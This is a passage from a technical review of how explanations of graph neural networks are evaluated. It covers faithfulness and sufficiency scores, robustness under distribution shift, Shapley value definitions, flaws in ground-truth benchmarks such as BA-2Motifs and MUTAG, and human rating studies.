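Other 2025 papers report similar problems. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization on Graphs via Progressive Inference* (2025) found a significant gap between the causal parts that existing methods select and the true ones. It proposes selecting the causal parts in several steps, from easy to hard, which improved performance by up to 6.86% on datasets with severe shifts. Halder, Dissanayake and Dutta (2025), in *Learning Invariant Graph Representations Through Redundant Information*, note that supposedly invariant representations often retain spurious components.

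### When only the whole graph is a faithful explanation

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues also asked what a perfectly faithful explanation would be. They call an explanation strictly sufficient if no change to the complement changes the network's output, strictly necessary if every change to the explanation does, and strictly faithful if it is both. For practical scoring, they average the size of the change in output, $d$, over a chosen set of altered graphs:

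$$\mathrm{Suf}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_R}\,d\big(f(G),f(G')\big),\qquad \mathrm{Nec}(R)=\mathbb E_{G'\sim p_C}\,d\big(f(G),f(G')\big)$$

Here $p_R$ produces graphs that keep the explanation $R$ and alter the rest, and $p_C$ produces graphs that keep the complement and alter the explanation. The faithfulness score is the harmonic mean of $e^{-\mathrm{Suf}}$ and $1-e^{-\mathrm{Nec}}$. For example, if altering the rest changes the output by 0.2 on average and altering the explanation changes it by 1.0, the two terms are 0.82 and 0.63, and the score is 0.71. In their experiments, $d$ is the sum of absolute differences between class probabilities. This sum cannot exceed 2, so even an ideal explanation scores at most 0.93.

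Under these definitions, if an ordinary GNN is injective, meaning that different inputs always give different outputs, the only strictly faithful explanation is everything that can influence the prediction. An explanation that leaves out even one such edge is not strictly sufficient, because deleting that edge changes the output. The strictly faithful explanation is therefore the whole graph in graph classification, and everything within $L$ steps of the node in node classification with $L$ layers.

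For an injective network, the strictly faithful explanation of nitrobenzene would be all 14 atoms and 14 bonds whatever the network had learned, so it would contain no information about the weights. The theorem depends on counting every change, however small. If deleting a ring bond moves the probability from 0.950 to 0.949, the explanation has to include that bond. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller explanation can still be faithful enough to be useful, so the theorem is a reason not to aim for perfect faithfulness, but it doesn't rule out useful explanations of ordinary GNNs.

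A self-explainable network can escape the theorem because its classifier need not receive the whole graph. Assume that the detector returns the same subgraph however the rest of the graph changes, and that the classifier is injective but receives nothing from outside the subgraph. Changes elsewhere then have no effect, and changes to the subgraph always do. Four features of the design help keep outside information away from the classifier:

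- Irrelevant edges get a weight of exactly zero.
- The classifier starts from the original node features. The detector's vectors already contain information from neighbouring nodes.
- The readout combines only nodes in the explanation, or at least weights nodes by their importance.
- No virtual node connects distant parts of the graph.

None of the six networks that Azzolin, Longa and colleagues examined fully met all four conditions. Adding the missing conditions sometimes helped. On Coloured MNIST with new colours, LECI's accuracy rose from 26% to 75% and its faithfulness from 0.48 to 0.61. On LBAPcore, however, the same changes lowered LECI's accuracy from 71% to 59% and its faithfulness from 0.43 to 0.21. Forcing weights to exactly zero can also disrupt training, and it reduced GSAT's accuracy on ordinary graphs from Motif2, a variant of Motif, from 92% to 53%.

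### Scores that change with the test

Faithfulness scores depend heavily on which altered graphs the evaluator allows. On ordinary Motif2 graphs, CIGA had the lowest sufficiency of the three networks. On graphs with a new base, it ranked first when the evaluator could replace the rest of the graph with parts of another graph, and second when the evaluator only deleted edges. The scores vary by up to 9 points between training runs, so some of these changes in rank may be noise.

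CIGA's result also shows that a network can have high sufficiency and still predict poorly. Its normalised sufficiency on the shifted graphs was 0.85, but its accuracy was only 46% on a task with three classes. A network that gives almost the same output for every graph will have high sufficiency, because altering the graph outside the explanation hardly changes the output.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues found that robust Fid⁺, which measures necessity, does not penalise an explanation for including irrelevant parts of the graph. Suppose only the two bonds of the nitro group matter, and an explainer returns those two plus ten irrelevant bonds. If the evaluator deletes each bond with a probability of 10%, the chance of deleting at least one important bond is 19% with or without the extra ten. If the evaluator instead deletes exactly one bond from the explanation, the chance is 100% for the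 two-bond explanation and 17% for the twelve-bond one.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues recommend this kind of fixed number, based on the average graph size in the dataset. When they enlarged GSAT's explanations from 30% to 90% of the graph, their necessity score fell from 0.54 to 0.34, while robust Fid⁺ rose slightly, from 0.18 to 0.21.

### Why finding the right subgraph is not enough

Even when a detector selects exactly the right motif, the prediction can still depend on the base graph. For example, in the network that adds up edges, a detector might give motif edges a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0.3. The training graphs have 20 edges outside the motif. With the sum readout, which counts every edge twice, a graph with a house gets $2(6+20\times0.3)=24$ and one with a cycle gets 22, so a classifier that predicts "house" above 23 is always right on the training graphs. On new graphs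 with 30 edges outside the motif, the values are 30 and 28, so it predicts "house" for both, even though the detector still gives the motif edges the highest weights. If the other edges had a weight of zero, the values would be 12 and 10 for any base graph.

Azzolin, Longa and colleagues prove the general point: if the explanation is not strictly sufficient, some change outside it alters the output, so the network is not invariant. They also bound how much the average probability of the correct label can differ between ordinary and shifted graphs:

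$$\Big|\mathbb E_{\text{id}}\,p(y\mid G)-\mathbb E_{\text{ood}}\,p(y\mid G)\Big|\le \mathbb E\big[k_1\lambda_{\text{topo}}+k_2\lambda_{\text{feat}}+\lambda_{\text{suff}}\big]$$

Each $\lambda$ is the sum of a value for ordinary graphs and a value for shifted ones. The first two $\lambda$s measure how far the selected edges and node features are from the truly invariant ones, and $\lambda_{\text{suff}}$ measures how much the output changes when the rest of the graph does. The constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ describe how sensitive the network is to its input. Even if the selected subgraph matches the invariant one exactly, so that the first two terms are zero, the last term can be large.

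Across nine combinations of network and dataset, a higher sum of invariance and faithfulness was associated with a smaller difference in probability between ordinary and shifted graphs (correlation −0.83). This supports the theory, but only weakly, because there are just nine points and they come from three networks. The bound also applies to the change in performance, not its level, so a network that performs equally badly on both kinds of graph satisfies it.

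The proof also counts changes that produce graphs that would not occur in real data, and these may not matter in practice. To test whether an explanation is sufficient under a particular shift, an evaluator should replace the explanation's complement with parts of graphs from the new data.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

The way around the theorem assumed that the detector's choice does not depend on the rest of the graph. This assumption fails in RBGV, where the detector's choice of the green or violet node only encodes its count of red and blue nodes. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues prove that such a solution can achieve the lowest possible expected loss for GSAT and four other designs, provided that every graph contains a suitable set of nodes. The training objective therefore does not favor a real explanation over such a solution.

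They also found these solutions after normal training, without planting them. On RBGV, DIR and SMGNN (a network that penalises the share of the graph it selects) highlighted the green and violet nodes while classifying at least 98% of graphs correctly. EST rejected 70% of DIR's explanations and 87% of SMGNN's. On MNIST superpixels, SMGNN often selected background patches. Its accuracy was 87%, but EST rejected 99.5% of its explanations. On the same images, GSAT's explanations matched the digit with an AUC of 0.825, and EST rejected only 2.4% of them.

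These explanations are especially misleading under shift. The network's accuracy depends on how the detector counts red and blue nodes, and this counting may fail on larger graphs. The selected pattern, the green node, looks stable because it occurs in every graph from every source. Someone who checked only whether it still occurs in the new data would miss the risk.

*Why Self-Inconsistency Arises* describes a cheaper check: run the network on its own explanation and compare the new edge scores with the old ones. In four self-explainable networks trained on BA-2Motifs, the scores of motif edges stayed mostly stable, while those of some irrelevant edges changed. The paper attributes this to the altered surroundings, which affect edges whose scores come mainly from neighbouring messages. It then lowers the scores of unstable edges:

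$$\tilde m=\max\big(0,\,(1-\eta\,|m^{(1)}-m^{(2)}|)\,m^{(1)}\big)$$

Suppose an irrelevant edge scores 0.8 on the first run and 0.3 on the second, while a motif edge scores 0.7 both times. With $\eta=1$, the irrelevant edge falls to 0.4 and the motif edge stays at 0.7, so the motif edge now correctly ranks higher. The calculation adds only about 4–6% to the running time.

In this check, a score can change simply because the masked graph used in the second run is unlike the training data. A stable explanation can also be false. For example, if only the green node remains, the red and blue counts are tied at zero, so the rule that Azzolin, Teso and colleagues describe selects green again.

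Stability also depends on how strongly training limits the size of the explanation. In the paper's experiments with SMGNN on BA-2Motifs, even the scores of motif edges began to vary with their surroundings as this limit became stricter, and accuracy fell from at least 95% to 81%. A very small explanation from such a network is therefore a reason for more checking.

### Training on an explanation and testing under shift

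The explanation-generalization score (EGS) is the percentage increase in accuracy on shifted graphs when an explainer's output guides the training of a new network. The increase is relative to the accuracy of a network trained without that guidance, so a rise from 60% to 63% gives an EGS of 5, while a rise from 90% to 93% gives 3.3.

*Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* guides the network by adding a penalty to the usual loss:

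$$\mathcal L=\mathrm{CE}+\lambda\sum_{v}\Big(a_v\sum_c\nabla_v\log\hat y_c\Big)^2$$

Here $a_v$ is 1 for nodes outside the explanation and 0 for nodes inside it, and $\nabla_v$ is the gradient with respect to the features of node $v$. The penalty trains the network to be less sensitive to small changes in the features of irrelevant nodes.

The study uses two molecular datasets, MUTAG and Fluoride-Carbonyl, and two synthetic ones, in which graphs of one class contain triangles or pentagons. The other class consists of similar graphs with one edge missing from each motif. For each dataset, the researchers divided the graphs into quarters by a property, such as molecular weight or the number of motifs. They trained on one quarter and tested on the other three. Four properties for molecules and three for synthetic graphs give 16 and 12 training sets per dataset. With five folds, ten kinds of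 guidance (none, the ground truth or one of eight explainers) and four architectures (GCN, GraphSAGE, GAT and GIN), the total is

$$(2\times16\times5+2\times12\times5)\times10\times4=11{,}200\text{ networks}$$

The table gives the EGS for ground-truth guidance with attention networks, by the quarter used for training.

| Dataset and property | Lowest | Second | Third | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
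| Triangle, number of motifs | 3.59 | 3.41 | 3.06 | 10.58 |
| Triangle, motif size | 8.70 | 3.55 | 4.47 | 6.43 |
| Pentagon, number of motifs | 1.42 | 3.35 | 4.55 | 7.76 |
| Pentagon, motif size | 4.06 | 2.37 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| MUTAG, molecular weight | 10.35 | 5.95 | 2.73 | 7.22 |
| MUTAG, rotatable bonds | 3.97 | 4.62 | 3.72 | 0.01 |
| Fluoride-Carbonyl, molecular weight | 0.49 | 0.70 | 3.27 | 5.04 |
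| Fluoride-Carbonyl, rotatable bonds | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.40 |

Because each value is the best of three test results, guidance with no effect would still show an average gain of about 2.5% if the results varied independently with a standard deviation of 3%. Eleven of the 32 values are below that. The larger gains are more convincing. The researchers also filtered the molecules so that only the positive class contained the motif, which makes the motif a more reliable predictor than it would be in unfiltered data.

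On MUTAG, most explainers improved accuracy on shifted graphs, though much less than the ground truth did. Input×Gradient, which multiplies each feature by its gradient, lowered accuracy in two of four cases. On Triangle, where most explainers scored zero, only PGExplainer and Saliency, a plain gradient method, had gains, in three of four cases. Attention networks benefited most from guidance.

Because EGS gives higher scores to explainers that find the causes of the label, it can score a faithful explainer below an unfaithful one. Suppose two explainers are applied to Zhao and colleagues' biased network. One correctly identifies the edges of the base graph that the network uses, and the other returns the motif whatever the network has learned. Training a new network with guidance from the faithful explainer would make it rely less on the motif, so its accuracy would probably fall when the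 base graphs change. Guidance from the other explainer would help accuracy. EGS would then rank the second explainer higher, even though the first is more useful to anyone who wants to understand the original network.

### Before explaining a shifted graph

The first step is to check whether the input is unusual. Out-of-distribution detection scores how much each input differs from the training data and flags those that score above a threshold. For graphs, a simple score is the distance between the vector that the explained network computes for the input and the nearest training vectors. The user can compute the same distance for held-out graphs and set the threshold at the value that 95% of them fall below. About 50 in 1,000 ordinary graphs will then be flagged by mistake. The distance to the nearest cluster centre in OPEN could serve the same purpose.

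The network's own vectors are not enough to detect a shifted graph, because they can omit what makes it different from the training data. The edge-counting network gives every 26-edge graph the value 52, so a plain ring of 26 nodes would get the same value as a graph with a house, although the training data contain nothing like the ring. Comparing the number of nodes, the degrees and the node features with their ranges in the training data would reveal the difference.

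A detector that examines only inputs cannot tell whether the relation between a pattern and the label has changed, so checking this requires labels. With 100 labelled graphs from the new source and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, which is small enough to reveal a large loss of accuracy. The same sample can show whether the pattern in an explanation still predicts the label. If most new molecules with the pattern belong to another class, the explanation may describe the network correctly, but the prediction should not be trusted.

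The explainer also needs to be checked on the new graphs. A user can refit PGExplainer on them without labels, because it learns from the network's predictions. If the refitted version selects different edges, the old one probably did not generalize to the new graphs. The user can also compare its explanations with those of a gradient method, which is not fitted to the old graphs. Stability under small random changes, as in the noise test of D4Explainer, is weaker evidence here, since changing a few edges at random does not resemble a shift to a new source of data.

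Finally, the user can test sufficiency with a procedure from Azzolin, Longa and colleagues. The user keeps the explanation, replaces or alters the rest of the graph, and stops as soon as the output changes by more than a chosen amount. Replacements should come from both the old and the new data. If 5% of the allowed changes would alter the output that much, eight attempts have a 34% chance of finding one and 50 attempts have a 92% chance. A change in output shows that the explanation is not sufficient for that set of graphs, unless the way the parts were joined caused it, which the user can check quickly by joining the same parts with different edges.

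## Likely under the data, right to experts, or true of the network

The compound 4-nitrobiphenyl consists of two benzene rings joined by a single bond, with a nitro group on one of them. Without hydrogens, its graph has 15 atoms and 16 bonds. Suppose a network predicts "mutagen" whenever a molecule contains a carbon bonded to one nitrogen and two other carbons. A network could learn this rule from data in which the toxic groups NO₂ and NH₂ are usually attached to rings, because it covers both groups.

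| Explanation | Likely under the data? | Toxic group to an expert? | Used by the network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ring without the nitro group (6 atoms) | Yes | No | No |
| The nitro group (3 atoms) | No | Yes | No |
| The carbon next to the nitrogen, with its three neighbours (4 atoms) | No | No | Yes |

The plain ring has the same graph as benzene, an ordinary molecule, but removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. Deleting the two bonds of the nitro group also leaves the prediction unchanged, because the nitrogen is still attached to the ring. The four-atom fragment alone is enough for the prediction, although it contains two aromatic bonds outside a ring, which no real molecule has.

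Networks trained on the original MUTAG must differ from the experts in a similar way. Müller, Martinkus and colleagues point out in *DT+GNN* (2022) that every molecule in that dataset has a nitro group, so having one cannot separate the classes. They reached 89% accuracy with a simple rule that counts atoms by their number of bonds.

### Two ways to fill in what is missing

Researchers who explain models of tabular data disagree about whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". The dispute concerns Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the input's features. The calculation adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the expected output when it is added. This requires an expected output $v(S)$ for an input $x$ of which only the features in $S$ are known. There are two common definitions:

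$$v_{\text{model}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{data}}(S)=\mathbb E\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

The interventional definition, $v_{\text{model}}$, draws the unknown features $X_{\bar S}$ independently of the known ones, so it can create impossible combinations. The observational definition, $v_{\text{data}}$, uses only values that occur together with the known ones.

Take the earlier network that ignores chlorine and outputs 0.9 with an amino group and 0.1 without one. Suppose half the molecules in a dataset have both chlorine and an amino group and the other half have neither, so the average output is 0.5. For a molecule with both, the interventional values are 0.4 for the amino group and 0 for chlorine. The observational values are 0.2 each, because learning that a molecule has chlorine is as informative as learning that it has an amino group.

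Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right definition depends on the application. They trained a model to predict loan defaults and let hypothetical applicants set their most important features to the average, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when interventional rather than observational values determined the order. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes measured in leukaemia patients. Here, observational values identified more of the 40.

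The loan test favours the interventional definition by design, since both change one feature while leaving the others alone. If a real applicant earned more, other features would probably change too. In the gene experiment, observational values took six hours to prepare. Interventional values did about as well when used with a different linear model, which spreads weight over correlated genes and took seconds to fit.

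*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger case for staying close to the data. Its experiment used generated points with 20 features, in which outliers differed from normal points in the first five. A model detected the outliers with 100% accuracy, but interventional Shapley values failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Observational values failed far less often. The interventional calculation had combined features from different points, and the model classified many of these combinations as outliers.

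Chen, Janizek and colleagues did not encounter this problem in their experiments because they used only linear models, which follow the same rule on unlikely inputs as on likely ones. Graph neural networks do not, so Frye and colleagues' objection applies more strongly to them.

Frye and colleagues' other main argument is that interventional values can hide a bias. They fine-tuned an income-prediction network to depend less on a person's sex, and it still made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values barely changed. This result gives auditors a good reason to use observational values, but it also means that these values cannot distinguish two models that agree on the data, even if one behaves dangerously on other inputs.

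*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice of definition as controversial. Chen, Janizek and colleagues are right that no definition suits every purpose, but a user who chooses the interventional one for a neural network also has to check that the network's outputs on unlikely inputs are meaningful.

### What each kind of test misses on a graph

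Deleting part of a graph resembles the interventional approach, and completing a graph around an explanation resembles the observational one. BA-2Motifs illustrates the trade-off between them. A network that counts edges and a network that recognises houses agree on every whole graph in the dataset, so a test that uses only these graphs gives both the same score. To tell them apart, a user has to test them on a graph outside the dataset, such as one made by adding an edge to the tree part of a graph with a cycle. The new graph has 26 edges, so the edge-counting network predicts "house".

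The difference matters for debugging, because the edge-counting network will fail as soon as the graphs change size. It matters even more for security, because an attacker can choose inputs from outside the training distribution. If one ordinary graph in a million triggers a flaw in the network, a test on 1,000 ordinary graphs has a 0.1% chance of finding it, but an attacker who knows about the flaw can trigger it every time.

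Conversely, testing on unlikely graphs can reveal mistakes that don't matter in practice. For example, the network that predicts "house" when the sum exceeds 51 predicts "cycle" for a house without its base graph. If the network only receives whole graphs in use, it will never make this mistake, and the result does little to explain why it classified a whole graph correctly. Evaluations should report results on likely and unlikely graphs separately, because an average could hide a serious flaw or exaggerate a harmless one.

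### When the ground truth is not the network's reason

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021) showed in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* that an explainer can do its job and still disagree with the ground truth. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises the main pitfalls:

- **Bias terms.** A network can predict one class by default and look only for evidence of the other. No part of a graph in the default class is then the reason for its prediction.
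- **Redundant evidence.** If part of a motif is enough to identify the class, a faithful explanation need not contain the rest.
- **Trivial explanations.** A method that ignores the network, such as one that always returns the nearest neighbours, may match the ground truth.
- **Weak or mismatched networks.** A network that has not learned the task well, or whose architecture forces it to use other parts of the graph, has no reason to rely on the motif.

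Faber and colleagues also warn about graphs with two sufficient motifs, like the molecule with two nitro groups.

Müller and colleagues confirmed two of these pitfalls with a network whose reasoning they could read directly. They trained a GNN in which every node is in one of a few discrete states, then replaced each small neural network inside it with a decision tree. On BA-2Motifs, the resulting model was 100% accurate. It predicted "house" if at least five nodes were in the state for belonging to a house, and "cycle" otherwise. In their example of a cycle, only one of the five cycle nodes received a high importance score. An explainer that highlighted the whole cycle would match the ground truth perfectly but misrepresent how this network made its prediction.

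On Tree-Cycles, the network classified nodes after two layers, when no node could have received information from the whole six-node cycle. The only node outside the cycles with exactly two neighbours is the root of the tree, so the network did not need that information. It classified each node by whether the node's neighbours had two neighbours each.

Different architectures can also learn different rules from the same data. In *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024) trained three networks that all reached 100% accuracy. One, a graph echo state network (GESN), passes messages with fixed random weights and trains only its final classifier. On BA-2Motifs, a threshold on the average number of neighbours separates the classes perfectly, as in the counting example. Such a threshold also perfectly separates the classes in BA2grid, where one class has a grid motif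 and the other has none. The researchers therefore defined a second ground truth, the nodes with more than three neighbours, and compared explanations from Integrated Gradients with both ground truths.

| AUC for Integrated Gradients | BA-2Motifs: motif | BA-2Motifs: high-degree nodes | BA2grid: motif | BA2grid: high-degree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESN | 0.776 | 1.000 | 0.808 | 1.000 |
| GIN | 1.000 | 0.412 | 0.863 | 1.000 |
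| GraphConv | 0.893 | 0.958 | 0.904 | 0.952 |

On BA-2Motifs, the GESN appears to use the average, while the GIN appears to use the motif. Anyone who tested Integrated Gradients on the GESN against the usual ground truth would wrongly conclude that the explainer is mediocre.

The evidence on BA2grid is less clear. For the GIN, Integrated Gradients matches the high-degree nodes perfectly, but CAM, which splits the output into a contribution from each node, matches the motif better (0.954 against 0.822). Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda note that gradients tend to be larger at nodes with many neighbours when the features carry no information. The match with the high-degree nodes, the second ground truth, may therefore come from how the explainer works rather than from the rule the network uses.

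Trivial explanations are also a problem in practice. Amara, Ying and colleagues found in *GraphFramEx* that personalized PageRank did best on synthetic node-classification benchmarks. PageRank scores nodes by how easily a random walk from the explained node reaches them, without using the trained network.

Comparisons with ground truth can still be useful despite these pitfalls. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2022), which introduced CF², compared explainers on three datasets with known motifs. Scores based on the network's output ranked the explainers in much the same order as agreement with the motifs did. One would expect this if the networks had learned the motifs, but the correlation does not show whether a new network has.

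### Benchmarks that avoid some of the pitfalls

Faber and colleagues built three benchmarks, called infection, community and negative evidence, and no explainer they tested did well on all three. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduced ShapeGGen, a synthetic graph generator designed with the same pitfalls in mind. The paper also found that explainers fail when the ground-truth explanation is large.

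*B-XAIC Dataset* (Proszewska, Danel and Rymarczyk, 2025) addresses the problem of the default class with 50,000 real molecules and seven tasks, such as detecting boron, any halogen or a ring of more than six atoms. The labels follow exactly from the structure. In the boron task, an explanation for a molecule without boron passes only if no atom's score is an outlier, because nothing in the molecule should stand out. Explanations for molecules with boron are scored by AUC. The table gives averages over the tasks for a GIN, whose F1 score was at least 92.9% on every task. The last row is calculated from the definitions.

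| Explainer (scores for atoms) | Motif present: AUC | No motif: share that pass | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.84 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Deconvolution | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| The same score for every atom | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

Saliency and Guided Backprop usually find the motif, but they often highlight something even when the motif is absent. The two columns have to be read together, because the average is a poor way to rank explainers. A method that gives every atom the same score would beat all of them on that measure.

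Proszewska and colleagues take the GIN's high accuracy as a sign that it uses the right chemistry. This inference is plausible for boron, where the motif is a single atom, but less certain for larger patterns, where part of the motif may be enough to predict the label.

*A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks* (Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues, 2025) bases its ground truth on what a GNN can learn. It uses the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, which gives each node a colour. Like the $d$-patterns described earlier, a colour summarises a node's surroundings as far as a message-passing network can distinguish them. The method looks for a colour that is much more common in one class, discards the graphs that break the pattern, and uses the surroundings of the nodes with that colour as the ground truth. The resulting collection, OpenGraphXAI, has 15 datasets of 901 to 5,872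 molecules each.

This guarantees that a network can learn the motif, but not that it will, because the discarded graphs may have been the only ones that ruled out a simpler rule. Ten of the datasets also have a motif for only one class, so the default-class problem remains. The motifs need not mean anything to a chemist, so the collection is suitable for testing explainers but not for learning chemistry.

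Comparing an explanation with chemical patterns can create an unrealistic input. *Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) warns that when a fragment is cut out, the chemistry software RDKit fills the broken bond with a hydrogen, so the fragment may match a pattern that the molecule does not contain. The comparison should therefore use the atoms in their original molecule. For BBBP, which has no known motif, the paper instead checks whether the explanation highlights a fragment with a small polar surface area when the model predicts that a compound enters the brain, and one with a large area when it predicts the opposite.

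### What human ratings measure

Graphs are harder to read than images or text, and Dai and colleagues note that understanding an explanation often takes domain knowledge. Recent studies that asked people to judge explanations measure different things.

| Study | Raters | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GnnXemplar* (2025) | 60 participants | Choose between text and a subgraph, five times each | Text preferred in 200 of 300 comparisons |
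| *Fragment-Wise Interpretability* (2025) | Chemists with at least a master's degree | Judge explanations of solubility predictions in 19 questions | The paper's own method, SEAL, preferred |
| *From Nodes to Narratives* (2025) | The researchers themselves: one for a citation network, four for Amazon products | Rate two explanations in each of 10 tasks, without knowing which method produced them | Scores for GNNExplainer and the paper's own method, GSPELL |

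In *GnnXemplar*, both versions presented the same explanation, so the study measured which format people preferred, not whether the explanation was correct. The analysis treated the 300 answers as independent, although each person gave five. The preference is probably still real, because even if everyone had given the same answer five times, a preference by 40 of 60 people would be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.01). The one question without a significant preference used a deliberately small and simple subgraph, which suggests that text helps mainly when the subgraph is large.

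In *Fragment-Wise Interpretability in Graph Neural Networks via Molecule Decomposition and Contribution Analysis*, chemists compared SEAL with seven other methods. Each question also included two random explanations as a control for how often experts accept an arbitrary highlight. The chemists' preference for SEAL is evidence that its explanations fit chemical knowledge, but not that they are faithful to the network, because a chemist would reject a correct explanation of a network that predicts solubility for a bad reason.

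The evaluation in *From Nodes to Narratives* is the weakest of the three. Hiding the source of each explanation reduces bias, but researchers may recognise the output of a method they built.

*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* criticises human evaluations for relying on simplistic tasks or subjective opinions. A more informative study would show participants a graph, change part of it, and ask them to predict the network's new output. If participants given the explanation predicted better than those given a random one, the explanation would have conveyed something true about the network.

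### Choosing a standard for a purpose

*Ignoring Directionality Leads to Compromised Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2025) distinguishes developers, who want to know how a network decides, from auditors, who check its compliance, and from domain experts, who compare it with what they know. The same explanation may not serve all of them.

| Purpose | What the explanation should describe | Graphs to test it on |
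|---|---|---|
| Debugging | The network, including its mistakes | Likely graphs, then unlikely ones that separate competing rules |
| Security | The network | Any graph an attacker could submit |
| Scientific discovery | How structure relates to the label in the data | Likely graphs, with several networks |
| Justifying a decision | The network's reason in this case | Graphs that could exist for this person or object |

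Agreement with experts is a poor way to judge explanations used for debugging, because an explanation that reveals a fault would look strange to an expert. For example, the explanations that matched the motifs were the misleading ones for Zhao and colleagues' biased network.

When the goal is discovery, a network is only a means of studying the data. Frye and colleagues show that as a model's predictions approach the true probabilities, its observational Shapley values approach a measure of how well each feature predicts the label. An inaccurate network therefore gives poor evidence about nature, even if the explanation is perfectly faithful to the network. Using several architectures also helps, because when structures are correlated, each architecture may rely on a different one.

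Experts can help by checking the method on cases where the answer is known, but requiring every explanation to match existing knowledge would rule out discoveries. Physical measurements are better evidence than expert opinion. *Explainability Methods from Machine Learning Detect Important Drugs' Atoms in Drug-Target Interactions* applied four attribution methods to networks that predict how drugs bind to proteins. The atoms they selected tended to be in direct contact with the protein. The methods also often agreed with each other, but this is weaker evidence because all four use gradients and may share the same errors. Neither result shows that changing one of these atoms would change the binding. Testing that requires a laboratory experiment.

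Justifying a decision takes two separate judgements. If an explainer says that a bank's network flagged an account as fraudulent because of three transactions, the bank first has to establish that the network relied on them. Only then can an expert judge whether they are a good reason to block the account. If the bank simply chose the explainer whose output experts like best, it could justify a bad decision with a convincing reason that the network didn't use. If the bank also tells the customer what would have changed the decision, the change has to be possible, which rules out deleting a past transaction even if that would have changed the network's output.
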